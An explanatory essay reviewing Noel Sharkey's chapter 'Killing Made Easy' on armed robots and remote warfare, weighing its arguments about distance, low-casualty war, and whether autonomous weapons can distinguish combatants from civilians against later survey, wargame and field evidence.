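# Noel Sharkey's "Killing Made Easy": the case against armed robots and remote warfare

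## What the chapter argues and which weapons it describes

Noel Sharkey's "Killing Made Easy" is the seventh chapter of *Robot Ethics*, a 2012 MIT Press collection edited by Patrick Lin, Keith Abney and George Bekey. It deals with armed robots, meaning any uncrewed machines that carry weapons, whether or not a person steers them. Sharkey argues that these machines make killing easier for soldiers and war easier for governments. He also argues that the robots armies were planning, which would choose their own targets, could not comply with the laws of war.

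Sharkey is an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield. He has a doctorate in psychology and is known to British television viewers as the head judge of *Robot Wars*. He told Times Higher Education for *Danger, danger* (2009) that he became aware of the subject in early 2007 and then spent six months reading US Air Force plans. In an interview from about the same time, *Moral and Legal Aspects of Military Robots*, he says that his background is not in ethics, calls himself an "ethical mongrel", and describes his first job as providing a sanity check on what the technology can do.

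Sharkey had already published much of the chapter's material. In *Cassandra or False Prophet of Doom*, published in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, Sharkey (2008) reviewed the published US military plans, asked whether AI could separate combatants from innocents, and discussed the duties of AI researchers who take on military projects. The chapter cites this paper for the claim that US forces mean to remove the human from the decision to fire. *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics*, a two-page article in *Science* in December 2008, covered robots that look after children and old people and robots that fight. (*Robot Ethics* has a chapter on each topic. The one on care is *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* (2012), by Noel and Amanda Sharkey.) The *Science* article points out that a computer program needs a clear definition of a noncombatant and that the treaties don't supply one.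 A third 2008 paper, in *RUSI Defence Systems*, compared future robots with a sensor-guided bomb, and a 2009 paper dealt with proportionality.

By then Sharkey had combined several of these pieces. Whole paragraphs of *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009), which he wrote for a German computing magazine, reappear in the chapter almost word for word. That article doesn't discuss soldiers' reluctance to kill or wars becoming easier to start. The chapter adds both topics, and it is still noticeable where they were added.

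### The basic terms

A remotely piloted drone is an uncrewed aircraft flown from a distance by a person who decides when to fire. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Sharkey (2018) defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same words in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems aka "killer robots"*. An aircraft that takes off, navigates and lands by itself but fires only when a person decides is not an autonomous weapon in this sense, because it does not choose its own targets.

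Military writers say a person is "in the loop" if they make each firing decision, "on the loop" if they supervise and can stop the machine, and "out of the loop" if they have no part in the decision. The first two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Sharkey classes every armed drone of the period as "man in the loop", yet he also reports that operators sometimes had very little time and could only choose whether to veto an attack, which is an on-the-loop role.

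The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the treaties and customs that limit how wars are fought. Most of the chapter's argument depends on two of these rules. Discrimination, usually called distinction, is the duty to attack only combatants and military targets, and it protects wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The rule therefore allows some civilian deaths, and commanders have to judge how many.

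Sharkey presents proportionality as the modern equivalent of Thomas Aquinas's doctrine of double effect, under which a person may sometimes cause a harm that he foresees but does not intend. Sharkey mistakenly joins the doctrine's conditions with "or", as though any one of them were enough, whereas philosophers usually state the doctrine as requiring all of them. On his wording, killing any number of civilians would be blameless as long as nobody intended it. Nothing later in the chapter depends on this mistake.

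### The weapons

The figures in the chapter come mostly from 2004 to 2010, when the United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Sharkey puts the number of ground robots in the region at 150 in 2004 and between 6,000 and 12,000 a few years later. The higher number matches Brookings' *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, which gives 150 for Iraq at the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later and about 12,000 by the end of 2008. Nearly all of these robots were unarmed. They inspected caves and buildings, searched cars and dealt with roadside bombs. Sharkey does not object to this work, which he credits with saving many soldiers' lives.

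One US unit improvised the first ground robot to kill by strapping Claymore antipersonnel mines to its MARCbots, cheap four-wheeled machines with a camera on a stalk for finding explosives under vehicles. The unit sent the robots down alleys where insurgents might be waiting in ambush and set off the mine when a robot found insurgents. Sharkey concludes that commanders who can use an armed robot to keep soldiers out of danger probably will.

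SWORDS, the purpose-built version, was used less. It was a small Talon robot that could carry a machine gun, a heavy rifle, grenade launchers or antitank rockets, and a soldier fired it by remote control. The US Army sent three to Iraq in June 2007, at a reported $200,000 each. As far as Sharkey could tell, they never saw action, and other accounts support this. Magnuson writes in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* (a report for *National Defense* magazine) that the Army kept them in fixed positions behind sandbags. An executive of the manufacturer asked why the Army did not just put the gun on a tripod. The turret had moved without a command, and although the gun never fired by itself, the Army's program executive, Kevin Fahey, said that "everybody lost confidence in it". In *Pandora's Box* (a paper for the US Naval War College), Shay (2010) quotes an official statement that an infantry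 division had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty but had not used the gun in combat.

Shay, an Army officer, also notes that the operator of a ground robot had to stay close, usually within a few dozen yards in a town, because concrete and steel weaken the radio signal. Control by satellite from another continent would have added a delay of about half a second, long enough for a robot at walking pace to run into the bomb it was looking for. Ground robots of that generation put the soldier no farther from danger than around the corner, so Sharkey can only mean aircraft when he writes of the ultimate distance weapon.

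The aircraft were the MQ-1 Predator and the MQ-9 Reaper. Air Force crews flew them from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, thousands of miles from the fighting, and could go home to dinner with their children after a shift. The Predator carried two Hellfire missiles. By Sharkey's figures, it flew 250,000 hours up to June 2007 and another 150,000 in the next fourteen months, and it passed a million in 2010. His 2009 article gives 400,000 hours by the end of 2006, so the early counts are rough. The larger Reaper, in service over Afghanistan from October 2007, carried up to fourteen Hellfires or a mixture of missiles and bombs. The number of Reapers over the war zones doubled to twenty within a year. The CIA used its own drones to carry out the first Predator missile strike in Yemen in 2002, and it would not explain how it chose its targets.

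None of these aircraft was an autonomous weapon. Sharkey's argument about autonomy relies on plans, mainly the U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009–2047*, which the service's leaders approved in June 2009 (*Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan*, 2009). The planners expected machines to complete the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting in microseconds or less. Humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions, and AI would make combat decisions within legal and policy limits "without necessarily requiring human input".

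Sharkey quotes this passage accurately enough but omits the date it gives, 2047, and the paragraph that follows. In that paragraph, the planners say that machines could be authorized to make lethal decisions only after political and military leaders settle the legal and ethical questions, including who is responsible for mistakes. They want that discussion in the near term, and Sharkey also wants early debate. They later add that humans would keep the ability to override the system. The plan is good evidence that the Air Force was preparing for autonomous weapons, but weaker evidence that it meant to have them regardless of how those questions were settled.

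Some existing munitions chose targets in a crude way. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, mentions a cruise missile that could pick a target once it had reached its area of operations. Sharkey's own example is the BLU-108, a submunition that parachutes towards the ground, fires a rocket to spin itself upwards and throws out four warheads. Each warhead uses an infrared sensor to find hot objects and a laser to check their profile. It can tell a vehicle from a field, but not a tank from a bus. Sharkey thinks that robots of the next twenty-five years would at best discriminate like this, and their greater range worries him a good deal. The BLU-108 covers a footprint of 820 feet, so a person who aims it carefully has in effect chosen the target, whereas a mobile robot can travel until its fuel or battery runs out.

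Since then, armed drones have become common. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia* that the United States and Iran account for 86 percent of world military drone exports, most of them bound for Ukraine and Russia. In *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, Allen (2026) finds that easier access to drones has given non-state armed groups an advantage. Autonomous weapons, which then appeared in planning documents, are now the subject of international negotiations. States were discussing rules for them in November 2026, as Foulkes (2026) reported in *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*.

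### The argument in steps

Sharkey does not number his claims, and he moves between piloted and autonomous machines with little warning. For instance, he lists the dangers of "risk-free" war at the end of a section about programming ethics into robots. His argument can be rearranged into five steps, the first two of which apply to every armed robot, including one that a person steers.

1. Fear of being killed and reluctance to kill both hold soldiers back, and both weaken as the enemy gets further away. A drone lets its operator kill from another continent, and unlike a missile it can change its task after it arrives. Killing becomes easier. (The evidence for the reluctance is old and disputed, as Sharkey partly admits.)
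2. A government that loses no soldiers meets less opposition at home, so it can start and continue wars more easily. Sharkey adds that the safety may not last, because the other side can attack civilians instead and other countries will build the same machines.

The last three steps of Sharkey's argument concern only autonomous weapons, so they depend on his forecast that armies will not be content with piloted machines. His reason is economic. Commanders want one soldier to launch a large attack by many robots, and one soldier cannot steer several at once. Shay's observation that each ground robot in 2010 needed its own operator supports this reasoning, because a force of such robots saved no personnel and would do so only once the robots were autonomous.

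3. An autonomous weapon cannot discriminate. Its program would need a definition of a civilian that the laws of war do not contain, its sensors can report little more than that something is human, and it cannot work out what people intend.
4. It cannot judge proportionality. There is no agreed measure for weighing dead civilians against military advantage, so there is nothing to compute.
5. Nobody can properly be held responsible when it kills wrongly. Punishing a machine is pointless, and the blame spreads along a chain from manufacturer and programmer to general and operator. Here Sharkey follows Sparrow, who concluded that using such weapons is therefore not legitimate.

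The two groups need different replies. If a machine could recognise civilians perfectly, step 3 would no longer hold, but the first two would be unaffected or even strengthened, since more precise weapons make war politically easier. And a treaty against autonomous weapons would not restrict a Predator flown by a pilot in Nevada.

Within the second group, step 4 depends heavily on step 5. Sharkey says that commanders cannot calculate proportionality either, and that they decide by subjective judgement almost daily. If so, the lack of a formula cannot by itself disqualify the machine. The remaining objection is that a machine, in his view, can neither exercise judgement nor answer for it afterwards, whereas a commander can do both.

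In a newsletter article of winter 2008, Sharkey wrote that remote-controlled and semi-autonomous machines carry "only the same ethical responsibilities as a traditional air strike", and he called autonomous robots a special case. By the time of the chapter, he was more concerned about remote-controlled weapons. He writes that having a human in the loop makes very little difference to villagers in Waziristan, the region of Pakistan where Predators had struck repeatedly since 2006. He cites Pakistani press reports that drone attacks had killed fourteen al-Qaeda leaders and possibly more than six hundred civilians, but warns that no one knows the true number. In *Automating warfare is ethically dangerous* (2011), he complains that an "illusion of accuracy" was leading forces to use drones in places where many civilians died.

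### What Sharkey asks for

Sharkey's closing requests are milder than his argument. He calls for urgent international discussion because he knew of no guidelines on autonomous robots in war and no talks about them. At the least, he wants states to discuss how to limit the range and action of such weapons before they spread. He regards their spread as inevitable, and by his count forty-three countries already had military robot programs. The limit on range follows from the example of the BLU-108, whose small footprint leaves the choice of target to the person who aims it. Sharkey also wants specific new laws that constrain the use of autonomous weapons rather than merely accommodate it.

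Sharkey argues that new laws are necessary even if autonomous weapons already break existing ones, because a determined government could still make a legal case for using them. The proportionality rule allows some civilian deaths, so lawyers could defend releasing the weapons wherever enemy fighters were likely to make up most of the dead. Legal review of new weapons also has gaps. When the Predator first carried Hellfire missiles, US military lawyers held that the aircraft and the missile had each passed review and that the combination needed none. The combination of an autonomous robot and an approved gun might escape review in the same way.

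The chapter does not explicitly propose a ban. In the 2009 article, Sharkey had written that the only humane course was to "severely restrict or ban" deployment until international talks had considered how the weapons might pass a test of their ability to distinguish innocent people. The chapter keeps the sentences around this one, so the omission looks deliberate. He may have doubted that anyone could draft a ban. In the interview he foresees trouble with definitions, such as whether a cruise missile counts as an unmanned system, and asks for serious debate about the possibility of an arms control treaty. By 2012 he was openly calling for prohibition in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, published in the *International Review of the Red Cross*.

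## How distance and low casualties are said to make killing and war easier

Sharkey first argues that distance weakens both fear and reluctance to kill, and he introduces the point with a short history of weapons from stones and bows to bombers and missiles. Armies have lost battles because frightened soldiers ran, often after misreading the situation, but drone operators in Nevada are out of range of rifles in Waziristan. The effect on reluctance to kill is less obvious, and most of Sharkey's evidence concerns it.

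### Did soldiers refuse to shoot?

Sharkey's main authority is S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian who interviewed infantry units after combat in the Second World War. Marshall claimed that only 15 to 20 percent of riflemen had been able or willing to fire. Sharkey concedes that critics have sharply attacked Marshall's methods and that the percentages may be wrong, but he maintains that other studies of battles support the general finding. The criticism is more damaging than he concedes, because in 1988 the historian Roger Spiller pointed out that Marshall's surviving notebooks contain no tallies from which to calculate such a ratio. An officer who usually sat in on the interviews could not remember Marshall asking who had fired. Robert Engen later read questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had filled in during the same war and found little sign of men holding their fire. Some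 soldiers surely don't shoot, but Marshall probably had no data to support his number.

The other studies are by Richard Holmes, a British military historian, and Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer. Sharkey takes hit rates from Holmes. At Wissembourg in 1870, French troops fired 48,000 rounds at Germans advancing across open fields and hit 404 of them, a hit rate below 1 percent. A group of British soldiers surrounded by Zulu warriors scored one hit for every thirteen rounds fired at point-blank range. In Vietnam, by one estimate, troops fired more than 50,000 bullets for every soldier killed. Grossman's best-known example is from Gettysburg. Of 27,574 muskets recovered from the battlefield, 90 percent were still loaded. Some had been loaded several times, including one that held twenty-three charges.

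All of this evidence has more ordinary explanations than a reluctance to kill. Frightened men aim badly, smoke hides the target, and a rifleman shooting at a distant, moving figure will usually miss, whatever he feels about killing. In Vietnam, soldiers fired much of their ammunition just to keep the enemy's heads down. Grossman holds that new training had by then got 90 percent or more of American riflemen to fire, so by his own account the 50,000 bullets can't be a sign of reluctance. At Gettysburg, men hit while waiting or advancing dropped loaded muskets, and in the din a soldier could ram down a second charge without noticing that the first had failed to go off. A mistake is a less likely explanation for the one musket that held twenty-three charges. Grossman also argues that artillery caused most deaths because the gunners were far from their victims, but a shell also kills more people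 than a bullet does.

Holmes tells of a British lieutenant in the First World War, George Roupell, who walked along his trench hitting his men on the backside with his sword because they were firing into the air. The men may have been reluctant to kill, afraid to raise their heads far enough to aim, or both. Sharkey's evidence can't separate reluctance from fear. The difference matters for drones because a drone removes the operator's fear of being shot, but it removes the reluctance to kill only if that reluctance depends on physical distance.

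### Drone crews

Sharkey repeats Grossman's argument that the distance between killer and victim can be psychological as well as physical. His example is the old observation that most deaths in battle came after one side had turned and run. A bomber crew that never sees its victims has both kinds of distance. A drone crew may watch a man for days, see him with his family, and stay overhead after the strike to count the bodies, so in some ways it sees more of the victim than a rifleman would.

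Sharkey mentions that, "according to some", moving between battle and home life within a single day was causing a new kind of battle stress. This complicates his argument, since people who find killing easy might be expected to suffer less from it, but he does not pursue the point. Later studies found real but limited harm. In a survey of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, published by Wayne Chappelle and colleagues in 2014, 4.3 percent reported symptoms severe enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder, a lower rate than is usually found among troops returning from Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2013 Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. The drone pilots had more mental health problems, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for age, previous diagnoses and similar factors.

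Drone crews seem to suffer about as much distress as other pilots. This doesn't refute Sharkey, because an operator can fire without hesitation and still be distressed for years afterwards.

CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) describes a direct test of this idea by the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and colleagues. More than 330 students at a Californian university operated a machine that they believed was grinding up ladybugs, though it harmed none of them. One group was in the same room as the machine. The other two operated it over Skype, with one group believing it was elsewhere in California and the other believing it was in Virginia. Everyone had to kill at least two ladybugs and could then kill as many as they liked. Students in a different room from the machine killed more than those in the same room. Those who killed more also reported fewer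 negative feelings about it.

Ladybugs don't shoot back, so the result can't be due to fear, and in this respect the experiment is better evidence for Sharkey than anything in Holmes or Grossman. It also suggests that a video link does not cancel the effect of being elsewhere. But the results for Virginia and California differed little. If people respond the same way to human targets, which is a big assumption, killing is easier when the killer is absent, and thousands of extra miles add little. Artillery crews and bomber pilots were already absent in this sense, so a drone would make killing easier than it is for an infantryman, but perhaps no easier than it has been for artillery crews since 1914.

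### Five consequences of "risk-free" war

Sharkey accepts that commanders have a moral responsibility to protect their soldiers, and then lists what might follow if they succeed completely.

The first consequence Sharkey describes, and the one for which critics of drones most often cite him, is that citizens will care much less about what their forces do abroad, apart from the cost, if no bodies come home. He calls this passing the Dover test, which measures how much the number of dead hurts a government's chances of re-election. The test is named after the air force base in Delaware where the dead arrive in flag-draped coffins. He says "body-bag politics" has been a major restraint on American military action since Vietnam.

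Sharkey also warns that people living under occupation will not trust an army that confronts them with armed machines. His warning concerns ground robots, which armies had barely used as weapons at the time.

The third and fourth points come from the legal scholar Paul Kahn, who wrote about riskless war in 2002. He argues that an enemy that cannot reach a stronger country's soldiers may attack its civilians instead, at home or abroad. Kahn also argues that soldiers are permitted to kill one another because each side exposes the other to risk. Once one side runs no risk, that permission ends and the fighting becomes more like policing, which allows force only against the guilty and treats the deaths of bystanders as unacceptable. Sharkey reports this conclusion without Kahn's reasoning. Commentators had already used the word "policing" for the Kosovo war of 1999, which NATO fought from the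 air without losing anyone in combat. NATO used mostly crewed aircraft, so "risk-free" war is older than the armed drone.

The last item is proliferation. J. S. Canning, a US Navy engineer, predicted that other countries would see how easy the technology was and copy it with fewer safeguards, until Americans faced "our own distorted image on the battlefield". The drone exports to Russia and the armed groups flying drones in Africa show that he was right about the copying.

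Sharkey offers very little direct evidence for these claims, and they conflict with each other. If "risk-free" war brings terrorist attacks and enemy drones, it does carry risk, and voters have a reason to oppose it. The danger is that a government can benefit politically from a war with few casualties of its own years before anyone retaliates. Sharkey acknowledges how little he can prove in the chapter's final sentence, where he writes "We don't know" whether autonomous robots will lead to less public pressure to prevent wars.

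### The CIA's drone campaign

US drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia were already the closest thing to a test of these predictions. In *How Will Trump Wage War?*, Macdonald and Schneider put the number of strikes at around 50 under George W. Bush and more than 500 under Barack Obama. No American pilot could die in these strikes. The president also did not need a new vote in Congress, because a law passed after the attacks of September 2001 already authorised force against those responsible.

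In October 2009 Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, asked the United States to explain how the CIA was accountable for the people it killed. Officials declined because the operations were covert. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, replied publicly in 2010 that American targeting practices, including drone strikes, "comply with all applicable law". Alston answered in a report the same year that the law requires states to disclose their procedures and safeguards, and that without disclosure they have a "virtual and impermissible license to kill". Sharkey sides with Alston. Koh may have been right, but nobody outside the government could check, and the people targeted could not appeal or surrender.

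The secrecy also explains why the death tolls are so far apart. Sharkey cites Pakistani press reports of more than six hundred civilian deaths by 2009. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, using news reports and its own fieldwork, eventually estimated that between 424 and 969 civilians had been killed in Pakistan since 2004. In 2016 the US government estimated that 473 strikes from 2009 to 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 civilians. Its estimate covered several countries besides Pakistan, so the gap is even larger than it looks, although the estimate left out the Bush years. The Bureau and the government had different evidence and may not have agreed on who counted as a civilian.

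The campaign is an ambiguous test of the Dover argument. Americans may have tolerated it because no soldiers died, or because their government told them so little. But the strikes were popular among people who had heard of them. Alfano, Clarr and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Drones*, cite polls from 2012 and 2013 in which 48 to 83 percent of Americans supported them. They also find that Obama's administration took advantage of this support. In the five weeks before national elections between 2009 and 2016, the weekly incidence of drone strikes in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen rose by 35 percentage points, nearly half its average of 76 percent. Airstrikes by crewed planes did not increase. When unusual cloud hid the targets in one country before an election, strikes in the other countries increased, which is hard to explain by militant activity.

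There were only four such elections, and Alfano and colleagues find no similar pattern under Donald Trump, who had handed much of the authority over strikes to the military. Their result also concerns the timing of attacks in conflicts already under way. Still, it is some of the best evidence that a president will treat force as a political asset when it puts no American at risk, which goes further than Sharkey's prediction that such force would stop being a liability.

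### Do drones make wars easier to start?

Researchers have mostly studied this question with survey experiments, in which people read about an imaginary crisis and only the type of weapon varies. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about a planned US attack on al-Qaeda training camps in Yemen, using drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. Most people approved whatever the method. The odds that a respondent would give the strongest level of support were 28 percent lower with ground troops than with drones, but support did not differ significantly between drones and crewed aircraft. A second sample of 1,202 people recruited online gave similar results. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that Americans already regard air war as safe because their pilots so rarely die. On this evidence, most of the restraint that Sharkey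 fears losing had gone before drones arrived.

Even the small gap in support between drones and ground troops may be an artefact. A government's choice of drones can suggest something about the conflict, such as that the ground is especially dangerous, and respondents may react to that rather than to the drones themselves. Walsh repeated the study with McDonald in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020), but they led people to believe that the weather had determined whether drones or troops were used. The difference in support disappeared in all three experiments.

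The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found larger effects, though mostly among military officers. In *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), he presented 78 US officers and 303 civilians with a crisis in which a hostile state was developing chemical weapons, and asked whether to launch a raid with a moderate chance of success. In a separate survey, he asked 1,609 civilians whether they approved of the raid, and varied its chance of success as well as the weapon.

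| Who answered | Drones | Crewed aircraft | Ground troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers who would launch | 63% | 31% | 8% |
| Civilians who would launch | 57% | 52% | 61% |
| Civilians who approve, success likely | 77% | 61% | 53% |
| Civilians who approve, success unlikely | 40% | 20% | 16% |

Only two of the 25 officers offered ground troops would have sent them, which is striking even though the groups were small. A third of the officers offered drones gave the low risk to American forces as their reason. Among the 303 civilians, the weapon made no significant difference. It did in the larger survey, but people preferred a ground raid that would probably work to a drone raid that probably wouldn't. Sharkey's argument is about voters who stop objecting, but Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that he should have worried at least as much about military planners, who seem more sensitive to casualties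 than the public is.

Voters do have some influence. In an experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, described in *Public opinion and decisions about military force in democracies*, legislators were more willing to use force when they read that the public supported it. In four survey experiments in the United States and Britain, Johns and Davies found that support for military action fell moderately but consistently when more foreign civilians died. So if civilian deaths are reported, Sharkey is too pessimistic when he writes that only the expense will trouble the public once soldiers no longer come home in coffins.

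Evidence from real presidents is harder to interpret. *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2017) uses the verbs Bush and Obama chose to estimate their willingness to take risks, then compares this with their choice of weapons in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2013. Obama, the more cautious of the two, relied more on drones. But the comparison involves only two presidents, and Obama had many more drones available. Chavez and Gannon (2023) examine US operations over a longer period, from 1989 to 2021, and find that unpopular presidents use more high-technology forces.

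Both studies show leaders choosing drones over something else, but Sharkey needs cases in which they would otherwise have done nothing. A former official writing for CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, recalls that drones gave policymakers options where they previously had none. Some strikes in Yemen or Somalia probably would not have happened if a pilot had had to fly over the target, but nobody has shown how many.

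### Escalation

A weapon can make fighting easier to start without making it worse afterwards. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia denied having lost one. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet and a pilot died. Russia responded by bombarding Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, sending warships and imposing sanctions.

Lin-Greenberg reproduced this contrast in a wargame with seven teams, made up of 28 people with military experience. In the scenario, a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that it was a drone, and none of them proposed a retaliatory strike. The other three learned that four crew members had died, and all of them proposed one. Seven teams is a very small sample, although the result was unanimous. Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones lead to more frequent confrontations that are less likely to escalate.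 Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution* reports that he repeated this conclusion in a talk on his later book.

If he is right, Sharkey's second step holds for small uses of force and fails for large wars between states. But the wargame measured only how a country reacts to losing its own drone, while Sharkey's warning about terrorist reprisals concerns people whose relatives were killed by a foreign drone. His examples also involve opponents who could rarely shoot a drone down.

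A person decides when to fire in all of these scenarios. An autonomous weapon would protect its owner's soldiers just as well, so the same political temptation should apply, and a government could use such weapons in larger numbers. But the public might like them less. Walsh and Schulzke note that support for drones and autonomous weapons falls when survey questions mention harm to people or violations of moral norms.

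### The duty to protect soldiers

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues instead that if an army can do the same justified job without exposing its people to danger, it must. In his view, sending a pilot where a drone would do is wrong in the same way as withholding body armour. Sharkey can't simply reject this argument, because he accepts that commanders are responsible for protecting their troops.

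One answer is that Strawser's duty applies to a commander already fighting a war, whereas Sharkey is concerned with whether there should be a war. The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps, whose view Walsh and Schulzke summarise, argue that public opposition to losing soldiers is one of the main ways citizens hold a government to account. Without those losses, leaders may no longer need popular permission. Sharkey adds that when people say robots save lives, they mean the lives of their own side. Strawser's duty is owed to the soldiers and does not protect villagers who die in a strike that would otherwise not have taken place.

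This answer implies that soldiers should stay in danger so that politicians will hesitate to go to war. That implication is ugly, and the danger is unnecessary. Soldiers could stay out of range while a legislature restrained the government in other ways, such as by requiring a vote before each new drone campaign and the disclosure that Alston asked for.

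## Whether machines can tell combatants from civilians

With a piloted drone, a person at least looks at the target before firing. An autonomous weapon would have to recognise a combatant by itself, but Sharkey writes that robots "simply cannot discriminate between innocents and combatants". His reasons concern what sensors can detect, how the law defines a civilian, and whether a machine can infer people's intentions.

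### What sensors can detect

Sharkey used the BLU-108, a submunition that can't tell a tank from a bus, as an example of a weapon that can sense targets but not discriminate between them. He worried more about its successors. In 2008 the US Air Force asked companies for submunitions that could "reacquire" a moving target, and Sharkey pointed out that if the targeted truck overtook a school bus, the weapon might lock on to the bus.

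Sharkey also dismissed face recognition, because laboratory systems did not work well on moving people and British teenagers could beat surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. This is out of date. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million passing faces in live video and reported ten false alerts. But those cameras are at street level, and the system checks faces against a watchlist that the police draw up beforehand, so it would not identify a fighter whom nobody had listed.

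Military vehicles are easier to recognise. Sparrow (2016) argues in *Robots and respect* that tanks, mobile artillery and, to a lesser extent, warships have distinctive shapes and heat and radar signatures, and that existing systems could reliably distinguish them from civilian vehicles. In 2012 Sharkey thought that even limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances might take fifty years, which was far too cautious.

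Results in the field have been less impressive. In 2024 Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg on Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding targets in drone and satellite images. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30 percent in snow. The software has probably improved since then.

### Defining a civilian

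Sharkey says a computer could follow the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot" only if somebody gave it a precise definition of a civilian. Article 50 of Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines a civilian as "any person who does not belong to one of the categories" of fighters listed elsewhere in the treaties. A program could apply this negative definition by testing for each category and treating everyone else as a civilian, but the categories depend on facts such as membership of an armed force or militia, which a camera can't detect unless people wear uniforms.

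A program does not need a written definition of a combatant to recognise one. In 2012, the year the chapter appeared, a neural network trained on labelled photographs won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin without being given written definitions of the objects in them. A network could learn to pick out combatants from labelled examples in the same way.

But somebody still has to label the examples, and the labels imply a definition even if nobody writes it down. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham described in +972 Magazine an Israeli system called Lavender, which rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. One of Abraham's sources said that the training data labelled some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If so, the system learned to flag such workers, and tests against the same labels would have counted those flags as correct. The Israeli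 army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence.

A person's legal status can also change within hours. Under Protocol I, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, so a farmer may be a lawful target while burying a bomb at night and protected the next morning. Sharkey does not mention this rule, although it supports his argument better than the negative definition does.

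Sharkey does quote another part of Article 50, which says that anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. It is easy to program a machine to hold fire unless the evidence is strong, but this works only if the machine can detect when someone's status is in doubt. Sparrow similarly argues that a robot designed to refer hard ethical questions to a human operator would need much the same judgement to recognise a hard question as to answer it.

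### Reading intentions

Sharkey accepts that in a war between uniformed armies, autonomous weapons might cause much the same problems as ordinary bombing. Against insurgents, he says, a machine would need a theory of mind, the ability to understand what people intend and predict what they will do. His examples are children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. Sparrow adds places where men carry weapons as a matter of honour, old tanks that children climb on in playgrounds, and an unconscious soldier who looks to a sensor like one lying in ambush.

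The burial is an awkward example because many lawyers hold that armies may attack a member of an armed group even when he is not fighting. On that view, a soldier who held fire at the graveside would be showing more mercy than the law requires. Sharkey cares about mercy too, and quotes US Army Major Daniel Davis, who says a machine cannot show it. But a machine could comply with the law without showing mercy.

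Sharkey's flat claim that people understand one another "in a way that machines cannot" is harder to defend in 2026, when general-purpose AI models can often describe what people in a video are doing and suggest why. Doing this from a drone, with poor images and people trying to deceive the system, is much harder. Armies have published little about how their systems perform.

### Why a small error rate matters

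Even an accurate classifier will flag mostly civilians if combatants are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a town of 10,000 people includes 100 combatants, and a classifier correctly labels 95 percent of each group. It flags 95 of the 100 combatants and 495 of the 9,900 civilians. Only 16 percent of those flagged are combatants.

| Illustration: 10,000 people, 95% accuracy | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Combatants among those flagged |
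|---|---|---|---|
| 1% combatants, one check | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% combatants, two independent checks | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| 50% combatants, one check | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

To be right about nine in ten of the people it flags in this town, the classifier could wrongly flag at most about one civilian in 940. The same classifier does well where half the people present are fighters, so a battlefield test is a poor guide to how it would perform in a town. Human soldiers have the same problem when they guess from appearances.

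The second row shows how much a person in the loop could contribute. But the improvement depends on the person making different mistakes from the machine, so a person who simply trusts the machine adds nothing. The Uehiro Centre, an ethics centre in Oxford, published an early comment on Sharkey's warnings, *Four… three… two… one… I am now authorized to use physical force!*, which predicted that overloaded operators would rubber-stamp the machine's choices.

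### AI targeting in use

Abraham's sources described something close to this, saying that officers often spent about twenty seconds on each name from Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army had adopted the lists after checking several hundred names and finding that about 90 percent were correctly linked to Hamas. Few such figures for targeting systems have become public. Ninety percent is far better than the 16 percent in the illustration, but Lavender reportedly marked up to 37,000 people, so an error rate of 10 percent would mean up to 3,700 were wrongly linked to Hamas. The law also requires more than a link to Hamas to make someone a lawful target.

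Project Maven has a longer record, much of it secret. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) describes a 2019 strike in Syria during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the men inside died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, a person treated Maven's correct detection of a vehicle as proof of a threat, which is the confusion Sharkey expected of machines.

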